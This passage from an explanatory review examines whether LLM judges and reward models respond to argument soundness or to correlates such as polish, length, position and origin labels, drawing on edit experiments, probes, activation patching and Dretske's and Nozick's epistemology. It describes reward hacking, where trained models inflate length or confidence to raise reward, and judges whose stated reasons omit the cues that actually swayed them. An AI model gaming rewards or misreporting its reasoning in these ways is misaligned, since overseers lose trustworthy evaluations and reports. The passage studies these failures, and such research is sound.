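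Offering more grades does not necessarily help. All seven judges that Chen and colleagues compared used at least seven grades, but some grades were so rare that the number of usable cut-offs ranged from two to nine. Finer grades may also be noisier, because a judge with more grades to choose from has more ways to give a different grade on a second reading. Chen and colleagues planned to measure how much of the apparent insensitivity a finer scale would remove, but had not done so. Reward models are easier to test in this respect because they return scores with many decimal places.

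Chen and colleagues report a sensitivity rate that could be higher or lower than the true rate. They describe it as a lower bound, partly because a coarse scale can hide a response, but random changes of grade and reactions to side effects of the edits raise it.

### Edits that look like edits

Editing may leave traces in a text, and a judge may react to them. *RATE* gives some odd examples from changing the sentiment of neutral texts. One response contained a question about whether someone wanted to fold clothes so that they were always the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the question was whether the clothes were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". A lower score for the rewrite might reflect the strange wording more than the negative tone. In other cases, GPT-4o answered a question instead of rewriting it, until Reber and colleagues told it not to.

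Traces of editing matter most when they appear on only one side of the comparison. In the example with the typing errors, the rewriter's clean prose added 2.0 points of reward on its own. The double rewrite deals with this by comparing two edited texts. A simpler precaution is a sham edit, in which the same editor reworks as much of the argument but leaves it equally sound. A judge that reacts only to traces of editing should respond to the sham edits as strongly as to the real ones.

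Reber and colleagues also describe a check on the rewriter. If a rewrite changed only sentiment, rewriting it back should restore the original distribution of rewards. When they tried this on a set of chatbot responses, the distribution shifted, so the rewriting must have changed something else that affected the reward. Passing the check would not prove that a rewrite changed only sentiment, because two side effects might cancel out, or the return rewrite might undo a change that the first one introduced. They say the quality of a rewrite is ultimately a subjective judgement, since nobody has a perfect version to compare it with.

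### A causal measure that reacts to something else

Measures of causal dependence can have the same fault as the evaluators they test. Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before answering, and researchers have tried to measure whether the answer depends on those steps. Two such measures are Early Answering, which cuts the reasoning short, and Adding Mistakes, which inserts errors into it. Both record whether the answer changes.

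Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, tested these measures by inserting one sentence that gave away the answer. They kept all the original steps and varied only where the sentence appeared. The Early Answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on the position, and the Adding Mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54. Yu and colleagues argue that a good measure's score should hardly change. But some of the change may be correct, because if the first sentence gives away the answer, a model no longer needs the steps that follow, and its answer may really depend on them less.

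The training results are better evidence of a fault. Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, with each measure as part of its reward. When that measure was Early Answering, the written reasoning shrank to an average of 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 when the reward depended mainly on correct answers. Only 27% of the reasoning explicitly derived the answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that leaves out useful steps has to guess, and that a guess changes easily when any of the reasoning is cut. The score can therefore rise even though the reasoning contributes less.

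Their own measure shuffles the steps and leaves the wording of each one intact:

score = ℓ(original order) − average ℓ(shuffled orders)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to its original answer. When Yu and colleagues moved the inserted sentence around, this score ranged only from 0.07 to 0.12. But the score may not be on the same scale as the others, and it varied proportionally more than Adding Mistakes did, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 1.5. Shuffling also makes the reasoning less coherent, and it misses dependence on steps whose order doesn't matter. For example, if each step gives the price of one item on a bill, the total depends on every step but not on their order.

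### Correlates that nobody thought of

An experiment rules out only the correlates that the experimenter thought to vary. This is the hardest objection to answer, and better editing does not remove it. A judge might pass a test that varies soundness and polish independently because it relies on a third property, such as whether the conclusion repeats words from the premises. However many properties the experimenter tests, a critic can propose another, because nobody can make an argument unsound without changing some of its words.

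Chen and colleagues call their invariance rate an upper bound for a related reason. They argue that testing more kinds of irrelevant edit could only reveal more failures. But the rate is an average, so it could also rise if judges handled the new kinds well. Verdicts changed after 2.9% of edits to formatting, 5.3% of edits to register and 8.4% of changes in the order of clauses. Because these rates differ, a high average over the three kinds is weak evidence of how judges would handle a fourth.

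Varied edits make the objection harder to sustain, because a rival explanation has to fit all of them. Length cannot explain why a judge marks down both a claim that has gained a word and a claim that has lost one. Suppose a proposed cue is unrelated to soundness, so that each edit is equally likely to move it with soundness or against it. The chance that it moves with soundness in all of 10 independent edits is 1 in 1,024. A critic who proposed a thousand such cues would still find about one that fits. After 20 independent edits, the chance for each cue is about one in a million, and the critic would probably find none.

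The edits must be independent for this to work. If one rewriting model adds the word "clearly" whenever it breaks an argument, collecting a thousand of its edits instead of ten won't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the flaw. Using several editors, both people and models, reduces this risk. So does choosing at random who makes each edit, what kind of flaw it introduces and how long the result should be, because those choices then have no systematic connection with soundness. Random assignment also balances properties of the original arguments that nobody has identified, but it cannot balance something that every editor does when breaking an argument.

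Some interventions exclude a whole class of correlates without anyone listing them. When Pfungst first tested Hans with questions whose answers nobody present knew, he did not know about the questioner's head movement. The trials still ruled out every signal that depended on a person knowing the answer.

A similar design works for relations between two texts. For example, the claims "the method improved accuracy" and "the method reduced accuracy" can each be paired with a report that accuracy rose from 70% to 75% and with a report that it fell from 75% to 70%. Each claim is right with one report and wrong with the other, so neither the claim alone nor the report alone can predict the correct verdict across the four pairs. A judge that gets all four right must be combining the two texts, though perhaps by a crude rule that matches favourable words with rising numbers. The earlier experiment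 on warrants applied the same principle by using negated claims.

No finite set of edits can exclude every rival explanation, since a judge that had memorised the correct verdicts for those texts would also pass. Experiments in general have this limit, but if a critic names a specific cue, the experimenter can test it. The practical risk is a cue that accompanies soundness in all the tested texts but not in the texts people later give the judge. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for making reward models rely less on a predefined list of attributes, starts from the observation that the attributes that matter vary between datasets. A list of correlates that is adequate for policy essays may therefore miss some that matter for medical advice.

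## Can matched test sets, stated reasons or internal activations replace such edits?

Editing texts is laborious and error-prone. A researcher could instead choose test items in which a known correlate does not indicate the right answer, read the reasons a judge gives, or examine the internal activations behind its verdict. Such test items can provide much of the evidence an experiment would, but only about correlates that somebody has identified. Reasons and activations can suggest what a verdict depends on, but neither can establish it without an intervention.

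### Test sets that reverse or balance a cue

LLMBar tests whether judges can tell which of two answers follows an instruction better. In its adversarial part, the answer that looks better on the surface is worse by design. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judge models with publicly downloadable weights on this part. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first or second answer. On average, the judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Their median accuracy on an easier split was 89%.

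A score this low shows that most of the judges did not reliably recognise the better answer, but not what they did instead. Choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this set, so a judge that always chose the longer one would be right about 20% of the time. A judge could score about 46% by choosing the longer answer on 68% of items and assessing the rest perfectly, or by choosing the longer answer on 15% of items and guessing on the rest.

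On a set where the better answer is longer half the time, the first of these two judges would score 66% and the second 50%. On a length-balanced subset of LLMBar, the 50 judges averaged 48.2%. Most of them therefore seem to have been poor at identifying the better answer even when length no longer misled them, unless some other surface feature did. A few could still have been good judges despite the low average.

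Reversing a cue in a test set can reward the opposite bias, as it did in RewardBench. A judge that always preferred the shorter answer would score about 80% on adversarial LLMBar.

JudgeBench is closer to balanced. A classifier that Mukherjee and Sitaram trained to predict its labels from length alone was right 52% of the time. Norman and colleagues describe JudgeBench as 350 items, in fields including mathematics and coding, with labels that record objective correctness rather than preference. The next table gives kappas for four of the 21 judges they audited, on JudgeBench and on the human votes in MT-Bench.

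| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench votes | Kappa, JudgeBench | JudgeBench verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.396 | 0.325 | 38.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B agree with the votes to a similar degree but differ widely on JudgeBench. Length predicts almost nothing on JudgeBench, so it cannot explain a kappa of 0.875 there, and neither can order. Other simple cues are also unlikely explanations. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained classifiers to predict the JudgeBench labels from the activations of their 50 judges, and the classifiers were right only 54.8% of the time. Such classifiers would probably have found any easy surface cue that gave the labels away.

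The result is therefore good evidence that Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts depend on which answer is correct, but weaker evidence that the model follows the reasoning. A judge could solve a mathematics problem itself and choose the answer that matches its own result, without checking the steps. Testing whether a judge responds to sound reasoning would require answers that reach the right result through a faulty step. JudgeBench also appeared in 2024, before the model's release in February 2026, so the model may have seen some of the items in training.

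The scores of 45.6% on LLMBar and 0.875 on JudgeBench differ partly because they come from different judges. The 50 open-weight judges also did badly on JudgeBench, averaging 54.5%. If the two verdicts are equally common, that is a kappa of about 0.09, compared with about −0.09 on LLMBar. Norman and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.6 on LLMBar, so its high JudgeBench score does not show how it would handle answers designed to look better than they are.

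### Adjusting for a cue in ordinary data

A researcher can stratify an unbalanced test set by dividing the items into groups and scoring each group separately. The useful group here is the one where the cue does not match the object. In the earlier collection of 200 arguments, only the 20 mismatched ones distinguished the surface judge from the content judge.

Regression adjustment uses all the items at once. It estimates how much each property contributes to the verdict when the other stays fixed:

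*P*(judge says "sound") = *a* + *b* × soundness + *c* × polish

Soundness and polish are each 1 or 0. The content judge has *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0, while the surface judge has *b* = 0 and *c* = 1. The length correction in AlpacaEval works similarly.

Both methods depend on the disagreements. If *r* is the correlation between soundness and polish, it multiplies the variance of the estimate of *b* by:

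1 / (1 − *r*²)

When polish matches soundness on 90% of arguments, *r* is 0.8 and the factor is about 2.8, so the researcher needs about 2.8 times as many arguments as in a collection where polish and soundness are unrelated. With a 99% match, *r* is 0.98 and the factor is about 25. With a perfect match, the formula divides by zero, and the surface judge's verdicts would fit *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 exactly as well as *b* = 0 and *c* = 1.

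When there are many cues, regression can work with fewer mismatched arguments than stratification, because it assumes that soundness has the same effect however polished the argument is. That assumption fails for the strict judge, which says "sound" only when an argument is both sound and polished. In the collection of 200, regression gives this judge a *b* and a *c* of 0.5 each, which hides its rejection of all rough prose, just as averaging its effects did. Adding a term for the combination of soundness and polish would reveal this rejection, but the estimate would again depend on the few mismatched arguments.

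Like the earlier adjustment for polish, both methods correct only for cues that someone has recorded. LLMBar's designers ensured that disagreements occur, but only for the kinds of surface appeal they had in mind.

The disagreeing items may also differ from the rest in other ways. For example, most of the sound but rough arguments might come from engineers writing about technical subjects. If a judge rejects them, the cause could be the subject rather than the prose. An edit avoids this problem because the comparison is between two versions of the same argument.

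### Reasons that omit the cause

Judges often write a short reason for their verdict. If they always stated what decided it, nobody would need to edit the texts. Researchers have tested whether they do by planting a cue, checking whether it changes the verdict, and then looking for it in the stated reasons.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Each text carried a label about its origin, such as that an expert wrote it or that it dated from 1950, and the two labels in each pair were then swapped. When the labels dated the first factual answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, GPT-4o chose the first in 72% of pairs, compared with 42% after the swap. When the labels credited the first answer to an expert and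 the second to an unknown source, it chose the first in 62% of pairs, compared with 44% after the swap. Swapping the dates shifted Gemini's choices by 16 percentage points. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its stated reasons.

Some of the smaller shifts, of 3 to 7 points, amount to only a few pairs in 100 and may be noise. It can also be reasonable to prefer a recent answer or an expert's. An explanation of genetics from 1950 would probably be out of date, but a judge that used the date for this reason could have said so.

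The prompt helps to explain why the judge's stated reasons did not mention something that influenced its choice. It asked for the choice first and the reason second. A language model produces its output in order, so the reason came too late to affect the choice. The prompt also asked why the chosen response was better, not what had influenced the judge.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Several of GPT-4o's figures are identical in the two studies, so the second is not an independent repetition. The table shows some of the second study's results. The shift is the change in how often the judge chose the first text when the labels were swapped.

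| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift (points) | Reasons that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ethnicity | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

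The reasons were unreliable both in what they omitted and in what they mentioned. Claude 3 Haiku's choices among the stories depended heavily on a date that its reasons never mentioned. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in nearly half its reasons for the factual pairs, although swapping that label had almost no net effect on its choices. Changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

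All six judges are older models, which limits what the rates show about current ones, but the studies do establish that a judge's failure to mention a cue is poor evidence that the cue had no effect. Across all the labels, the average shift was larger for stories than for factual answers (23 points compared with 18), while the average rate of mention was lower (2% compared with 10%). Anyone relying on the stated reasons would have concluded that the labels mattered less for stories.

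### Making judges give evidence first

A judge's stated reasons might be more accurate if it had to give them before choosing. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this with five small open models that compared two summaries of the same document. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was no good reason to prefer either. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older method that extracts sentences from the document.

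Tapwal and colleagues showed judges false labels, took a verdict, and then revealed the true labels. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it in 76% to 85% of cases, compared with only 5% to 22% for judges that first wrote notes with quotations from the texts and then scored the summaries from those notes alone.

Some of this improvement may come from ties, because a judge that has no preference has less to revise. Without labels, the judges that wrote notes called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, while the direct judges almost never did. The summaries were about equal, so a tie was also the right answer and the procedure did help. But the experiment does not show that the notes would identify the cause of a verdict when one summary is better.

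Tapwal and colleagues also report that the stated reasons changed a great deal when labels appeared, even where the verdict stayed the same. They put the average difference at 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible), based on the angle between numerical representations of the two reasons. Values this high would mean that the representations pointed in largely opposite directions, which is implausible when both reasons concern the same pair of summaries. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the same measure gave only 0.08 to 0.28. The larger figures are therefore weak evidence that labels changed the substance of the reasons.

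### When a judge should respond to the label

Changing a label to see how the score responds can also mislead, because some labels are part of what is being evaluated. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) studied systems that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. For example, an entry for the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* does not match an entry for the film series, although they share a name and a director. The system decides "match" or "non-match", and a judge scores from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supports that decision.

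When Ravideshik and Kejriwal reversed the displayed decision and left the entries unchanged, scores moved by more than 2 points in 53% to 99% of pairs. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, and the stronger judges' scores moved more.

This resembles the experiments with dates and authors, but here the label is part of what the judge has to assess. If "match" is correct and deserves a 9, then "non-match" is wrong and might deserve a 1. Reversing the decision is therefore a relevant edit, and a perfect judge would change its score every time. Stronger judges may have changed their scores more partly because they were better at recognising a wrong decision. Ravideshik and Kejriwal say that the rate cannot separate proper sensitivity from bias, and they found that scores shifted in mixed directions.

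Better evidence of a fault is how often a correct decision scored higher than an incorrect one. Random scores would give 0.5. When the judge models saw the decision, this figure ranged from 0.12 to 0.87. When they saw no decision and had to decide themselves whether the entries matched, the comparable figure was 0.93 to 0.95 for biomedical entries and 0.98 to 1.00 for one system's pairs with distinctive names. The judge models could therefore often tell whether two entries matched, but they scored the displayed decisions badly.

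One version of the instructions told the judge to reason from the evidence in eight steps, but this did not solve the problem. A figure as low as 0.12 may, however, partly reflect the judge misunderstanding the task. If it scored how likely the entries were to match, whatever the system had decided, it would give low scores to correct "non-match" decisions.

A stated reason that identifies a real error is still useful because it shows that the model detected the error, but it does not show that the verdict depended on the error. Chen and colleagues found that their checking model described overstatements but dismissed them.

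### What a probe can find

The same gap between detecting something and acting on it appears inside the models. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes on the activations of the judges that had done so badly on LLMBar, without changing the judges themselves.

| Method on adversarial LLMBar | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| The judges' verdicts | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
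| Probe | 84.6% |
| Probe after removal of surface features | 68.6% |
| The same with shuffled labels | 50.7% |

The probes were trained on LLMBar's human labels, which the judges were not given. A probe could learn from those labels that shorter answers tend to be right on this benchmark, and that alone would give it 79.9%. The jump from 45.6% to 84.6% therefore does not show that the judges' activations encoded which answers were better when their verdicts were wrong.

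The 68.6% is more informative because Mukherjee and Sitaram used regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probe. The probe still did about 18 points better than one trained on shuffled labels, so the activations contain something besides those nine features that predicts the human labels. This may be a representation of quality or some unmeasured trace of how the worse answers were produced.

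Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes call for caution because they carried over to new data less well than a general representation of quality should. When applied directly to eight benchmarks outside their training data, the probes beat the judges' verdicts on only one. Training on several datasets together gave a gain of only about three points on a new one.

Across the eight benchmarks, the probes also improved most on the verdicts where length alone best predicted the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On JudgeBench, where length barely predicts the labels, the probes did no better than the verdicts averaged over both orders. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that reading activations helps when surface features have corrupted the verdict. The probes may also have done best where they had an easy cue to learn, though given the 68.6%, this cannot be the full explanation on LLMBar.

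Even a perfect probe would not show what the judge used. Suppose a judge computes two numbers for each argument, *s* for its soundness and *p* for its polish, and reaches its verdict by:

verdict = 0 × *s* + 1 × *p*

A probe could read *s* from the activations and classify every argument correctly even if the verdict depended only on polish. A language model represents many properties of a text because they help it predict words, but its verdict as a judge need not depend on all of them. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim that the preferred answer can be decoded and that changing activations can change the verdict, but they do not claim that the judges used the decoded information.

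### Changing the activations

To find out whether the judge uses *s*, an experimenter has to change *s* inside the model and see whether the verdict changes. The experimenter can copy in activations from a run on a different text (patching), remove a component or a pattern of activity, or amplify such a pattern.

Mukherjee and Sitaram carried out such interventions on 41 of the judges. In the patching experiment, they ran each judge on a pair of answers and replaced some of its activations with those from a run in which the answers were in the opposite order. For the typical judge, this first reversed most verdicts when they replaced activations 58% of the way through the model's layers. They could read the verdict directly from the activations only at about 91% of the way through. These depths are approximate, because they tested ten depths on 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

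This experiment shows where the verdict forms, but not which property of an answer it depends on. Swapping two answers swaps their quality, length and style together, so the patch can't separate the effects of these properties, just as an edit that changes both soundness and polish can't separate theirs.

The interventions on particular biases are more specific:

- **Position.** Removing the attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text) with the most influence on position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%. Removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others, by 51%.
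- **Length.** Mukherjee and Sitaram found a pattern in the activations that varied with length. Removing it changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference in the opposite direction.

The verdicts changed when the researchers intervened, which is much better evidence that the judges used position and length than a probe provides. But a judge that stops relying on a correlate does not necessarily start responding to the object. Removing the length pattern left agreement with the human labels unchanged, which fits the result on the length-balanced part of LLMBar, where the judges still did no better than guessing.

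Estimating a component's importance without intervening was unreliable. One common method, direct logit attribution, calculates how much each component adds directly to the model's output. Its results correlated at only 0.31 with the effects of removing the components. Mukherjee and Sitaram trace the discrepancy to indirect effects, which the method leaves out: 82% of the bias they measured passed through later components.

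They did not run the most important experiment here, which is to change the pattern that predicts the better answer, keep length and the other surface features fixed, and see whether the verdict changes accordingly. A pattern that a probe associates with soundness may also carry information about confidence or topic, so changing it could have side effects, as editing a text can. The change might put the model into a state that no real text would produce. The experiment also requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers do not have for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

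The experimenter must also find the right pattern. If every sound argument in the training data is polished, a probe cannot separate a pattern for soundness from one for polish. Separating them requires texts in which soundness and polish vary independently, and if such texts don't occur naturally, someone has to write or edit them.

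## When is a reliable correlate good enough?

Experiments on texts or activations take much more work than checking verdicts against labels. Developers who rely on accuracy alone can defend this in two ways. They can argue that an evaluator that is right about many varied items is probably responding to the object, because little else would explain its success. They can also argue that what the evaluator responds to doesn't matter, as long as its verdicts stay right wherever people use it. Each argument is sound under certain conditions.

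### Accuracy as evidence of a cause

*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) gives a general version of the first argument. A driver stops because he can see from the fuel gauge that he is almost out of petrol. The light that reaches drivers' eyes varies endlessly in shape, angle and intensity, but leads to the same belief. These inputs often share only the information they carry, so an explanation of the belief has to refer to that information. Similarly, if a judge recognises sound arguments about tax law, bridge design and medieval history, written by both good and bad stylists, those arguments may share only their soundness.

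Testing on varied arguments helps only if the variety separates soundness from its correlates. Suppose a judge marks 20 arguments from a source where polish is unrelated to soundness, and gets 18 right. That result is about 1,600 times more probable for the content judge, which is right 90% of the time, than for the surface judge, which would be right half the time. Another 20 arguments from the original collection would not favour either judge, because we would expect both to get 18 right. New topics would not help if the same careful and careless writers wrote about all of them. Clever Hans also succeeded with various questioners, but they all knew the answers. Accuracy therefore needs to hold within each source as well as on average.

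The starting odds matter too. Someone who gave a horse one chance in a million of doing arithmetic should still put the odds at only about 1 in 600 after seeing evidence that favors arithmetic by 1,600 to 1. A language model that can write sound arguments of the kind it judges is much more likely to be able to assess them, and even odds might be a fair starting point. But the model may not use that ability when it judges. A reward model trained on labels that an easy cue could predict deserves lower starting odds, because training rewarded it for learning the cue.

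If Claude Opus 4.6's high score on JudgeBench, for example, doesn't come from judging correctness, the remaining explanation is that the model relies on a cue that accompanies the correct answer in all the fields tested. The more varied the items, the fewer such cues there can be, and the more useful any remaining cue would be in practice.

### Sorting items from a tested population

Suppose an editor has 1,000 submissions from the population on which the surface judge was 90% accurate, and can read only 500 of them. A random selection would contain about 250 sound arguments. The surface judge would pick the 500 polished submissions, of which 450 are sound. The content judge would also approve about 500, about 450 of them sound. For choosing which submissions to read, a single reading by either judge is equally useful.

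The two judges' mistakes affect different people, however. The surface judge rejects 50 sound arguments, all in rough prose, so someone who reasons well but writes roughly will be rejected every time. The content judge would reject three sound arguments in a row from the same person only one time in a thousand. An editor who cares about fairness therefore has a reason to prefer the content judge, even though both are equally accurate.

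Dretske offers some support for relying on a stable correlation. A voltmeter indicates voltage only while its spring stays elastic. The spring could in principle lose its elasticity, but engineers treat it as fixed. Dretske calls such background facts "channel conditions", and accepts that deciding what counts as one is partly pragmatic. An editor might likewise treat the link between polish and soundness as fixed. But a manufacturer can choose and test a spring, whereas this link depends on how other people write.

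### When the population changes

Suppose writers start using software that polishes their prose without changing their reasoning. If every argument is then polished but only half are sound, a judge that relies on polish will approve them all.

| | Original population | Every argument polished |
|---|---|---|
| Surface judge's accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Content judge's accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share that the surface judge calls sound | 50% | 100% |
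| Surface judge's agreement with another surface judge | 100% | 100% |

The decline may be gradual. If a share *f* of the rough arguments becomes polished, regardless of soundness, the surface judge's accuracy is:

0.9 − 0.4*f*

When a quarter of the rough arguments have changed, accuracy falls to 80%. Repeated readings and agreement between surface judges don't reveal the drop. The share of approvals rises from 50% to 62.5%, but it would also rise if people had started to reason better. Only fresh labels or an experiment can distinguish the two explanations.

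*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind. In the training data, the phrase "Yes, you are right" tended to accompany correct answers, and the test data weakened that link to different degrees. At worst, an ordinary reward model was right 47% of the time, and a random one 49%. In a similar test of what the paper calls concept bias, the ordinary model's accuracy fell as low as 31%, which is far enough below chance to suggest that it was still following a cue that now pointed to the wrong answer.

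### Length under trained reward models

Optimising for a correlate does not always break its link with the object. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of training a language model on a reward while keeping it close to its original behaviour:

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β)

Here π₀ is the original model's probability of giving response *y* to prompt *x*, π\* is the trained model's probability, *r* is the reward, and β sets how strongly training discourages change. Suppose β is 0.2 and the surface judge gives a reward of 1 to a polished response and 0 to a rough one. Training then multiplies the odds of a polished response by e⁵, or about 148, but does not change the relative probabilities of the polished responses. If half the original responses were polished, and polish matched soundness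 90% of the time, the share of sound responses would rise from 50% to about 89%.

That result requires polish and soundness to be correlated among one model's responses to the same prompt. Finding that correlation across human writers, some careful and some careless, does not guarantee this. If polish and soundness are unrelated among the model's responses, training makes nearly all of the responses polished and leaves half of them unsound.

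Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that much of the reward gained in such training could come from longer answers. They trained reward models on preference data, then trained language models to earn high rewards. When the task was to write long answers to general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To estimate how much of the gain in reward was not due to length, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained. Few of the new answers were as short as the old ones, so this comparison relied on little data, but in a version that kept the model closer to its original behaviour the figure was still only 15%. It was 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

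Singhal and colleagues also tried to remove the reward model's correlation with length. The original model predicted 61.5% of held-out preferences on the general questions, and its rewards had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When they balanced the training data to remove the tendency for longer answers to win, the correlation fell to −0.13 and the accuracy to 52.6%, barely above guessing. The original model seems to have learned little besides length.

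Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. Language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to the untrained model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. Any preference the judges have for length cannot fully explain this result. The answers trained for length averaged 118 tokens. Choosing the longest of eight untrained answers gave an average of 141 tokens, but the judges preferred those only 48% of the time. The researchers suggest that a model trained to write more while staying close to its original behaviour learns to be more descriptive. A correlate may therefore have been a fairly good training target here, even though the reward ignored content.

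Training can still make answers longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that one standard method increased the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a rescaled reward, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on a benchmark judged by a language model rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Developers can now control length much better than in 2023, and Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise long correct answers.

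Controlling one correlate can create a different problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a modern reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less often right on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. They attribute it to training pressure moving from length to confidence. Some of the added confidence might come directly from the shorter length, since a shorter answer has less room for hedges.

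They also prove that scores on a fixed test distribution cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every item. The difference appears in the responses that the trained model then produces. They therefore recommend testing a corrected reward model by optimising against it and measuring changes in correctness and several other properties. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that a bias had gone.

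### Mediators and correlates

A thermometer can rely on the expansion of mercury because expansion is a mediator, meaning it lies on the causal path from the temperature to the reading. The surface judge relies on polish, which does not lie on the causal path from soundness to the verdict. Polish is related to soundness only because the writer's care contributes to both.

A mediator can still mislead, as when a hand around a thermometer's bulb raises the reading without warming the room. Nozick (1988) traces scepticism to this possibility in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged chapter from his 1981 book. Facts produce beliefs through intermediate links, which something else might also produce. People may therefore be able to manipulate an evaluator that works through a mediator, even though it does respond to its object.

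Length can be a mediator in one case and a mere correlate in another. Adding a missing step makes an argument both sound and longer, while padding only makes it longer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training in which a checklist determined the reward and the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses satisfied more of the items that asked for particular content, but length had essentially no relationship with the items that asked for a fault to be absent, so some of the growth was probably content that the checklist requested. Longer responses also make more claims, any of which may be wrong. The paper stresses that its findings about length are correlations and do not establish what caused the growth.

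### Tracking the truth

A reliable correlate is not enough to support a claim about what the evaluator responds to. If the surface judge calls a writer's argument sound, the writer has good evidence that it is, at least in the original population. But she would be wrong to think the judge was responding to her reasoning, even if polish and soundness always coincided. This matters when she revises a rejected argument, because repairing the reasoning alone will not change the verdict.

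Philosophers have asked a similar question about when a true belief is knowledge. Nozick requires that the belief "track" the truth, which adds two conditions. Applied to a judge that correctly calls an argument sound, they are:

- If the argument were not sound, the judge would not call it sound.
- If the argument were sound, the judge would call it sound.

Nozick explains why causation is not enough with the example of a person floating in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is in a tank. The belief is true and is partly caused by his being in the tank, but the psychologists could just as easily have given him the opposite belief. He fails the second condition, so he does not know that he is in a tank.

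Whether the surface judge meets the first condition depends on how the argument would have become unsound. A careless writer would probably have produced rough prose too, which the judge would have rejected, but an editor who broke one step would have left the prose polished, and the judge would have approved it. Nozick considers the situations closest to the actual one, without committing to a particular theory of closeness. For a finished text, a broken step seems the smaller change, so the surface judge fails the condition. An experiment avoids this ambiguity by specifying how the argument is changed.

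Nozick's account also makes knowledge depend on a person's surroundings. In an example he discusses, Henry sees a real barn in a region full of papier-mâché copies. He does not know that it is a barn, because he would have believed the same of a copy. If the only copies were in another country, he might know, even with the same eyesight. This supports assessing a correlate by the population in which people use it. But a change in population does not alter what causes a judge's verdict on a given text.

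Dretske considers which of several properties a state carries information about. His thermometer carries information about the temperature of his own room, and not about that of another room that happens to be equally warm, because only his own room affects the reading. His definition requires a lawful regularity, so if one boiler kept both rooms at the same temperature, the reading would apparently carry information about both. Opening a window in the other room would show that the reading did not depend on that room. The surface judge's verdict can be informative about soundness in the same limited way, as long as nobody disturbs the link between surface features and soundness.

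Dretske is stricter about what concept someone has learned. A child who learns to say "water" sees only samples that contain oxygen, so the child might have learned to recognise oxygen instead. Dretske suggests testing the child with rust and air, which contain oxygen but are not water. The properties that cause the child's response determine which concept the child has. A crossed test of a judge follows the same reasoning when it includes polished but unsound arguments.

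Philosophers also dispute what a state means when several things can cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains Jerry Fodor's version, the disjunction problem. If both dogs and blows to the head can trigger a mental symbol, a causal theory has to explain why the symbol means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head". One response appeals to function, as in Dretske (1984), *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, which defines a representational system as one whose function is to indicate how things stand with something else. On this view, a judge's verdict of "sound" would mean sound because developers gave the judge the job of indicating soundness. Its praise for a polished fallacy would then be an error rather than an accurate report of polish.

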